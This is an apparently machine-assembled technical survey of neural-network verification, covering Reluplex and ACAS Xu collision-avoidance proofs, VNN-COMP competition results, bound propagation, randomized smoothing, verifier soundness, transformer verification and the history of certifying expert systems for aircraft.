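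### What Reluplex proved in 2017

The ten properties were much harder. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
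| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
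| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

In all, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing. It split more than 1.5 million times for the first property, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations in each network.

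The counterexamples had two different explanations. For property 8, the network's output differed from the lookup table's, a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and the property was too strict. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Waldinger and Stickel had also found that a failed proof could expose a mistaken requirement in their work on rule programs. Here, though, the requirement had already been written down and looked reasonable.

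Reluplex could also prove local robustness, which means that no change to an input up to a stated size alters the network's decision. At one test point, it found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of 0.025 or less would do so. Proving a similar property for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

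The algorithm behind these proofs is sound in exact arithmetic, but that was too slow, so the program rounded its calculations. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said that these measures increased confidence without guaranteeing soundness, and suggested that future verifiers should produce proofs that a separate program could check. A version of Marabou, a later verifier from the same line of research, now does this. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) used the ACAS Xu networks among others to test ways of shortening such proofs.

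Verifiers have also become much faster. The annual verification competition still uses the ten properties and now applies the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives a limit of 116 seconds for each problem and notes that the original times ranged from seconds to days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limit. A tool that used the full time on every problem would finish in six hours. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours on a single network, and a tool must now solve it within two minutes to score. Some of the improvement comes from faster computers, including graphics processors, but the leading tools also calculate much tighter bounds.

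### From one decision to a whole encounter

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks it tested, but the property does little to prevent a head-on collision. At the speeds the property requires, two aircraft approaching each other close the gap by at least 1,940 feet per second. If they start 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet after about two-thirds of a second. A strong turn moves the drone only roughly 12 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a dangerously close pass is already unavoidable by the time the network gives its correct advice.

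To rule out such encounters, a proof would have to show that the drone turns early enough. It would also have to cover every later decision, because the system issues a new advisory each second and each turn changes the network's next inputs. A network could give a sensible-looking advisory every time and still turn a drone left, then right, then left again until it met the intruder. Researchers call a proof about a single decision "open-loop" and a proof about the repeated interaction between the network and the aircraft "closed-loop".

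*Reluplex* acknowledged this and suggested combining its method with work that accounted for the aircraft's motion. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had yet proved that the networks would prevent collisions from every starting position. Most closed-loop studies covered only a few scenarios or used simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* introduced two of these simpler systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, as open-source stand-ins for ACAS X, because parts of ACAS X were still under development and not public.

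### Collisions in the prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop safety of the same 45 networks for all the speeds and angles they were designed for. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A system that was unsafe under these conditions could hardly be safe under realistic ones.

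Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this second by second. If no possible earlier positions remained, the group was unreachable. If they got back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate, they had found a complete path to a collision.

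To make the number of network runs finite, they rounded the networks' inputs, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Rounding slightly changed the system they were analysing, so they replayed each collision they found with the original inputs. If the collision did not occur in the replay, they used finer rounding and tried again.

The attempted proof usually failed in less than a minute, because the original networks also allowed near collisions. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow drone. The system advised the drone to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was already too late. Bak and Tran thought a longer range might fix this. In another case, the intruder approached from behind. The drone was already moving out of its path and would have avoided a collision, but the system's advice turned it back.

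A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and involved a fairly slow intruder. A few seconds before the collision, the network switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment, the intruder was passing directly behind the drone, so the angle to it jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran considered this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

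They did obtain a proof when they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, and when they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks. A drone designer could build the rounding into the system. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table, and the method would work for networks of any size or type because it only has to run them. Rounding usually makes performance slightly worse.

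The developers of ACAS Xu had also tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which allowed for sensor errors and realistic manoeuvres and produced a near-collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. The results could not show whether the near collisions came from the errors or from the networks. Bak and Tran ran the same number of simulations under their own ideal conditions, and repeated this a hundred times. Each batch contained about 17 unsafe encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and most batches contained none when the vertical gap was closing. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, the drone's highest speed in an unsafe encounter was about 450 feet per second, whereas the backward search found an unsafe encounter at about 880.

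Estimating risk by simulation is still useful, because regulators need to know how often a system fails as well as whether it can. A collision-avoidance system may prevent far more collisions than it causes. But developers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran pointed out that this comparison can hide cases like the tail chase. They studied an early prototype. They also did not analyse the lookup table, so their results do not show how many of the collisions came from replacing the table with networks.

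### Proofs about the table-based ACAS X

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already combined advisories with aircraft motion in 2015, in proofs about the original form of ACAS X. They studied the version that advises pilots to climb or descend and modeled it as a hybrid system, one that mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. They used a theorem prover to establish in which positions each advisory was safe under stated assumptions. They then compared the results with the actual table and found some advisories that conflicted with their theorem.

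Their method divides the problem differently from Bak and Tran's. The theorem concerns the physics and doesn't depend on how the system chooses its advisories. It describes a safe envelope, the set of advisories that keep a collision avoidable in each situation. A controller that stays inside the envelope can never cause a collision, however long the encounter lasts. The argument is the same induction that Rushby used for the grocery bags. Here the invariant is that a collision is still avoidable, and each step is a new advisory instead of a rule firing.

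The envelope also makes open-loop proofs much more valuable. If a verifier proves that every advisory a network gives lies inside the envelope, the theorem implies that the network is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applied this idea to neural networks that give climb and descent advice, which avoids having to analyse the aircraft's motion and the network together. None of the ten properties in *Reluplex* was designed to fit such a theorem, so proving all ten would not have proved the network safe.

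The 2024 study found that these networks did not always stay inside the envelope either. In one situation, a network switched its advisory from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at that rate. The analysis took four to five and a half hours for some of the previous advisories.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) develops a design that combines the network with the table. The design divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to check whether the network agrees with the table throughout each one. The drone stores the table's answers for the boxes where the verifier does not prove agreement, and uses the network everywhere else. In an earlier version for horizontal advice, the network took up more memory than the stored answers.

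*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) replaces the network with a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a logical function compactly by storing repeated parts only once. The diagram can reproduce the table exactly, and engineers can check properties on it directly. For example, a slower intruder behind the drone cannot catch up, so the system should advise "clear of conflict". To check this, a computer combines the diagram for that situation with the diagram for the system and looks for any input that gives a different advisory.

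Both designs avoid errors that a network would introduce, but they preserve any unsafe advice already in the table. Ruling out such advice still requires a proof that accounts for the motion of the aircraft.

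## How far neural-network verifiers have scaled

An ACAS Xu network takes five inputs and has about 13,000 parameters, while an image classifier can take 150,000 inputs and have more than 100 million parameters. Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers on networks of many sizes at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists eight teams. Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026.

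### The 2026 competition

Each question in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers propose sets of related questions, called benchmarks, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The rules allow at most six hours in total for each benchmark. A question about a small sentence classifier had a limit of 20 seconds, and many questions about image classifiers had a limit of 100 seconds.

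A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It gets nothing for no answer and loses 150 points for a wrong one, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, correctly answered 963 of the 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers but scored zero on that benchmark because it answered 86 incorrectly. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

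The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won, answering 3,164 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 79%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had earlier worked with Tran to find the ACAS Xu collisions, had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write Vibecheck in two months.

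The winner's results varied with the type of network:

| Type of network | Benchmarks | Parameters per network | Questions | Answered by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 | 100 to 67 million | 1,662 | 98% |
| Convolutional and residual (mostly for images) | 11 | 13,000 to 138 million | 1,087 | 91% |
| Vision transformers | 1 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Other designs, such as controllers joined to image generators | 5 | 275 to 68 million | 424 | Over 99% |

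The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 verification problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while every transformer problem allowed all the pixels to change at once. Transformers also multiply quantities that depend on the input by one another, which makes their outputs harder to bound.

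The percentages also depend on which questions people propose. The transformer benchmark excludes questions that a basic verifier could already answer, which lowers the score. Almost a third of the questions are about the sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters, and this raises the score. Teams may also tune their tools for each benchmark.

Alpha-beta-CROWN left unanswered 40 of 200 questions about classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On a benchmark of traffic-sign recognisers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, it found counterexamples for 36 of 45 questions, but no tool proved any property.

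Giving a verifier more time helps only up to a point. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers by methods designed to make them easier to verify, then gave alpha-beta-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It failed to answer 5% overall, and 14% for the hardest network. Training for robustness also made the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, one network classified 57% of the images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for only 35% that the network would still be correct if each colour value changed by up to 8 of its 255 levels.

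### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Most tools begin by looking for a counterexample, repeatedly adjusting an input in whatever direction brings the network closer to breaking the property. If this fails, they try to prove that no counterexample exists. The leading tools do this with linear bound propagation, which, unlike interval bounds, tracks how each hidden unit depends on the inputs.

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The ReLU then lies between two straight lines:

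αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

Consider again the small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and output h₁ + h₂. The input to h₁ lies between −1 and 1, so l = −1 and u = 1, and the upper line gives

h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½.

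In the same way,

h₂ ≤ ½(x₂ − x₁) + ½.

When the verifier adds these, x₁ and x₂ cancel, which shows that the output is at most 1. This is the true maximum, and interval bounds could not establish it without splitting.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until the bound depends only on the inputs. To find an upper bound, it uses the upper line for a unit that raises the output and the lower line for a unit that reduces it. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

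The lines are often too loose to settle a question. Take a network with one input z, between −1 and 1, and output

y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(2z − 1).

The true maximum is 0.5, at z = 0.5. Suppose the verifier has to prove that y is always below 0.6. It uses the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second, which gives

y ≤ ½z + ½ − α(2z − 1).

If α is 0, this bound rises to 1 at z = 1. The best choice is α = ¼, which makes z cancel and leaves y ≤ 0.75. That is still not good enough, so the verifier splits the first ReLU into two cases:

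- Active (z ≥ 0): the first ReLU outputs z, so y ≤ z − α(2z − 1). With α = ½, the bound is 0.5.
- Inactive (z ≤ 0): the first ReLU outputs 0, and the second can only reduce y, so y ≤ 0.

Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property. If one case had failed, the verifier would have split it again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

Alpha-beta-CROWN is named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The alphas are the slopes of the lower lines. The betas incorporate the conditions created by splitting, such as z ≥ 0, into the bounds. They are needed because a condition on a unit deep inside a network does not usually correspond to a simple range of inputs.

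Splitting accounts for much of alpha-beta-CROWN's success. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits. It proved 544 properties, compared with alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,982.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard programs for computing linear bounds must hold all the network's weights and the bounds' coefficients on one graphics processor. They adapted methods used to train large models to divide the work among several processors, which makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

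### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee that works for much larger networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It builds a new classifier from any existing image classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

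Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of each class cannot change much.

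If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so people estimate it by sampling. They might run the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies and calculate a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence. The certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. More noise increases this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

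The method only needs to run the network, so the network's size and design hardly matter. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a classifier with about 25 million parameters, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For 49% of the test images, the smoothed classifier was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. That radius is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each value by about a third of one brightness level.

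The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the original network many times for every answer. That is probably fast enough for sorting photographs but may be too slow for a drone avoiding a collision.

### What to specify for an image

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, because specifying it requires only an image, its correct label and a limit on how much each pixel value may change, not a definition of what is in the picture.

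Writing "the network recognises every pedestrian" as a constraint on pixels would require a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could use it to detect pedestrians and would not need the network. Rushby's program for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had the same problem.

Local robustness is a poor substitute for a safety specification. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. Even an accurate network that is robust around every test image may miss a pedestrian in a wheelchair if no test image is close in pixel values to the image of that pedestrian.

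The competition's benchmark for YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in images, comes closer to the pedestrian case. Its property is that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any change to the image within the limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered 66 of the 72 questions, though for a much smaller network than the real YOLO. The property is still defined only for a particular image that contains a known object.

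Another approach is to specify changes in the world and calculate their effect on the pixels. In the MetaRoom benchmark, verifiers try to prove that a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves very slightly, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The range of values for each pixel is calculated from a detailed three-dimensional map of the room, so a proof depends on the map being accurate.

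Generative models, networks that produce images, let verifiers cover larger changes. In one benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a car that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The specification is stated in metres instead of pixels, and the verifier searches five inputs instead of thousands. Alpha-beta-CROWN resolved 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries.

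Such a proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce. If the generator's training data contained no cars in snow, the proof probably doesn't cover them. The proof also assumes that the car in the picture is at the requested distance. If the generator draws cars too close and the second network overestimates distance, the two errors can cancel, and the proof can succeed even though the second network would misjudge real photographs. People can test a generator on real images, but no verifier can prove that the generator covers everything a camera will see.

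In 2024, Ravi Mangal and colleagues proposed writing specifications in terms of concepts. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to measure how strongly an image matches a phrase. A specification can then require, for example, that whenever a network classifies an image as a truck, the concept "wheels" is stronger than "ears". They checked such statements by building a mathematical map between the network's internal values and CLIP's. The result therefore assumes that CLIP measures the concepts correctly and that the map is accurate, but CLIP and the map are also learned, and specifying their correct behavior is no easier.

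Specifying the meaning of a sentence raises similar problems. The safeNLP benchmark uses two classifiers, one that detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one that detects medical questions. Its designers altered each sentence while trying to preserve its meaning, for example by having a language model rephrase it. A separate network turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The property to verify is that the classifier assigns the correct class to every point in the box.

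Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck resolved all 1,080 of these questions and found the property false for 662 of them. A counterexample may not correspond to any real mistake, because many points in a box do not represent a sentence. Even when the property is true, another paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the network that turns sentences into numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

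### When a verified result is false

Even with a good specification, a verifier may report a proof of something false. Software bugs are one cause, and some benchmarks exist mainly to expose them. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks that encode random logical formulas. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark, and CORA, a tool from Munich, gave one. SoundnessBench, proposed by the alpha-beta-CROWN team, contains counterexamples hidden from the usual searches. On its 2026 version, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one, its only mistake in the main track.

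A wrong answer in the competition's totals can be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributed invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparable check for a claimed proof, and usually discover that one is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. If those proofs are correct, ACT is far ahead of every other tool on transformers. But its result needs independent confirmation, because the designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on two easier benchmarks.

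SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, without proving anything. It reports that a property holds if none of the values it found would break it. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition's scoring rewards correct answers regardless of how a tool reaches them. SobolBox reported 204 properties as true, received only two penalties in the whole competition, and got full marks on two benchmarks.

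Rounding is another cause of false results. With the 32-bit floating-point numbers that most networks use, a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216. If it then subtracts 16,777,216, the answer is 0, but if it does the subtraction before adding 1, the answer is 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic treats the two calculations as equal.

Szász and colleagues fooled verifiers with networks designed to exploit such differences, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had already shown in 2020 that the differences could also lead a complete verifier to wrongly certify an ordinary network. They searched for images that the verifier would only just accept, then found small changes to them that altered the real network's answer. Such an error is unlikely at a randomly chosen image, but an attacker would search for images where it occurs.

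The organisers of VNN-COMP had the same problem in 2025, when some inputs broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance for rounding and one without. In 2026 they required every counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly and checked it with one fixed version of the software. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they still gave the tool its points but did not treat another tool's proof as refuted. These rules make the scoring consistent, but they don't establish what the network will do on a customer's computer.

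A deployed system can differ from the verified model by more than rounding errors. Engineers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster on a small device, which produces a different network from the one they verified. Camera software may also resize or compress images in ways the specification doesn't cover.

A better remedy for bugs in verifiers is a proof that can be checked separately, which Marabou has been able to produce since Omri Isac and colleagues added the feature in 2022. Each proof is a tree of cases, with a short calculation showing that each case leads to a contradiction.

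The active case in the earlier example shows how this works. Let h be the output of the second ReLU, so that y = z − h. A ReLU's output is never less than its input or zero, so

h ≥ 2z − 1 and h ≥ 0.

Adding half of the first inequality to half of the second gives h ≥ z − ½, so y is at most ½. A counterexample would need y to be at least 0.6, so none exists. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find the multipliers, ½ and ½, but the checker only has to multiply and add. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

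Such a proof can be very long, because a verifier may split a problem into millions of cases. It also applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network may still behave differently. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring these proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal. The proofs would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck. It received no penalties in 2026, but a language model wrote its code, and with a checked proof users would not have to trust that code.

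### Transformers and language models

Transformers are the networks used in modern language models. They divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each as a list of numbers. Their attention layers combine information from different tokens, and other layers then process each token separately.

The transformers in VNN-COMP classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. Verifiers check their local robustness to changes of at most one level out of 255 in each colour value. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that better bounds let them verify robustness in many cases where existing methods could not. The advantage over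 earlier bounds grew with network depth.

A verifier that can only run a language model and observe its outputs cannot feasibly prove that a property holds for every prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, such a verifier must try every possible input. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier that examines the model's weights can avoid trying prompts one by one, but it still needs a compact description of the prompts to be covered, such as a grammar or a set of constraints.

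The published proofs about larger language models therefore concern much smaller claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on how much the attention in a single layer can change when the layer's inputs change slightly. It does this for layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the larger GPT-2 medium. The experiment on GPT-2's first layer used only five text samples, each of which took about a second. The bounds apply to the model's real weights, but only near those samples, and they do not determine what the model will write.

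Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a method for interpreting language models. The numbers inside a model are hard to understand, so researchers train a second network to reproduce them from a small number of features that people can label. One feature might be active when the text concerns growing bacteria. A safety auditor could use such features to detect a dangerous request, provided the second network reproduces the model accurately.

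Ladner and Althoff first tested how stable the features were. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed most of the 20 strongest features in the worst-affected layer. They then used a verifier to limit the error of the second network. For a set of possible internal values H, the property is that

|H − S(H)| ≤ δ

for every number in the list, where S(H) is the second network's reconstruction. For one of GPT-2's early layers, they proved this with δ below 1. That is a real guarantee but not a very reassuring one, because replacing words with synonyms changed the model's own values by about as much. The errors were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this was not just a result of loose bounds.

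Training the second network using the verifier's bounds reduced the proven error by about 90% in one layer. But the verifier could guarantee that a feature would survive when words were replaced with synonyms for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff also verified second networks for other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

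All of these proofs treat each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff used sampled sentences to estimate which values could enter a layer, because verifiers could not track a whole set of sentences through the complete model. They propose joining the proofs by showing that every possible output of one block of layers lies within the set of inputs already verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the set they had verified was about five times too small.

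## Getting learned software approved for aircraft

A regulator has to certify a neural network before an airliner can carry it, however much has been proved about the network. Certifying it means formally accepting that it is safe enough for a stated use. In the 1980s, NASA studied what certification would require of expert systems. Regulators and engineers are now writing standards for software that learns from data, and they face several of the same obstacles.

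### Why nobody could certify an expert system

NASA's Langley Research Center wanted knowledge-based systems that could advise pilots or run parts of a space station. In the late 1980s, Johnson wrote in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* that no credible method existed for validating them. A pilot in an emergency often has to follow such a system's advice at once, so the system must be as reliable as any other critical software.

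Teams assessing conventional software looked for disciplined engineering, documents tracing the code back to its specification, and no serious errors in the final tests. Developers of expert systems could provide little of this evidence. They often worked out what a program should do while building it, so they had no requirements to start from. They went straight from one prototype to the next, leaving no intermediate designs for assessors to compare with the code. They also lacked an agreed way to judge whether output was correct, because the task had no well-understood algorithm and the human expert was often unavailable.

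Johnson did not think conventional software was in a much better position. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not yet certified an airliner with flight-critical digital electronics, and people were still finding bugs in life-critical programs already in use.

In a 1987 conference paper, C.J.R. Green and M.M. Keyes described the vicious circle that Rushby later quoted, in which nobody required verification because nobody knew how to do it. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried to escape this circle but had trouble. Gilstrap reported in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* that Goddard's development method recommended written requirements but did not insist on them. Goddard planned to make them mandatory for highly critical projects, but it would let each project's manager choose the tests because nobody had enough experience to set standards.

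Gilstrap also argued that an expert system should not have to pass every test, since human experts make mistakes too. This rule is reasonable for what Rushby called desired competency but would be a poor one for minimum competency, where one failed test might mean that the program had advised a pilot to shut down the only working engine.

### What developers actually did

IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center surveyed people who built or used expert systems about how they checked those systems. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, by Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, reported 70 responses, 93% of them from developers. Most of the systems diagnosed faults, mainly in aerospace, and 70% were already in operation.

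| Survey finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Systems with no documented requirements | 52% |
| Respondents who followed no development model | 22% |
| Had trouble determining how much their tests covered | 63% |
| Had trouble validating the knowledge in the system | 60% |
| Thought the system less accurate than expected | 75% |
| Thought the system less accurate than the human expert | 62% |
| Thought it at least as reliable as typical conventional software | 96% of those with an opinion |

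The last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. A developer with no written requirements has no firm basis for counting failures, so the confidence may have come partly from having no way to be proved wrong. Only 11% named certification as a problem, perhaps because few of these systems had to be certified.

In follow-up interviews, Kelley and colleagues learned that many developers tried to test every important rule but never measured whether they had. Developers generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others, which would miss errors like those in the space-backpack program, where the order of the rules mattered.

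Kelley and colleagues also examined 50 verification requirements that NASA had written for conventional software on its planned space station. They judged that 34 could apply to expert systems without special difficulty and that the other 16 were unusually hard or impossible to satisfy. Nine of those 16 depended on either a conventional sequence of development stages or a detailed set of system requirements. This supports the view that undisciplined development caused much, but not all, of the trouble.

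The obvious remedy was training, so French and colleagues taught a four-day workshop on more than 50 techniques. When they contacted a sample of students some weeks later, most had not yet had a chance to use any. They then worked directly with Shuttle flight controllers on a program that monitored the orbiter's electrical systems. The controllers, who regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend", drafted some but did not follow the new approach as well as French and colleagues had hoped. Another project was supposed to assess prototypes for the space station, but no prototype was checked for correctness. French and colleagues called the overall results "moderately successful at best".

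The plan for the Shuttle program had been to count failures during realistic simulations and estimate the program's reliability from the count. This can work for ground-based advisory software that fails every few weeks. Software that keeps an airliner in the air has to be far more reliable than anyone can measure this way.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as less than one per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA Langley showed why testing cannot establish a rate that low in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

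The calculation needs only a simple model from reliability theory, which Rushby also sets out. If a program fails at a constant rate of φ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

R(t) = e^(−φt).

Suppose a program is just too unreliable, with φ = 10⁻⁹. A tester wants a failure-free test long enough that such a program would pass it only 1% of the time. That requires

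e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.01, so t = 10⁹ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

One computer would need about 525,000 years, and a thousand computers running in parallel would need about 525. If the program failed even once, the developers would have to fix it and start again. A year on one computer without a failure shows, at the same confidence level, only that the program fails less often than about once in 1,900 hours.

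Perhaps the tester could extrapolate instead. Reliability-growth models assume that a program fails less often as its developers remove faults, and they predict the failure rate from the failures seen so far. In an example Rushby gives, a program fails 10 times an hour at first and will fail 100 times in all. The model predicts a rate after t hours of

λ(t) = 10e^(−t/10).

By this formula, the program reaches a failure rate of one in a billion hours after only 230 hours of testing and repair. But the model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. A fault that appears only with an unusual combination of inputs may not cause a failure in those 230 hours, and checking the prediction would again take billions of hours of testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that growth models did not solve the problem.

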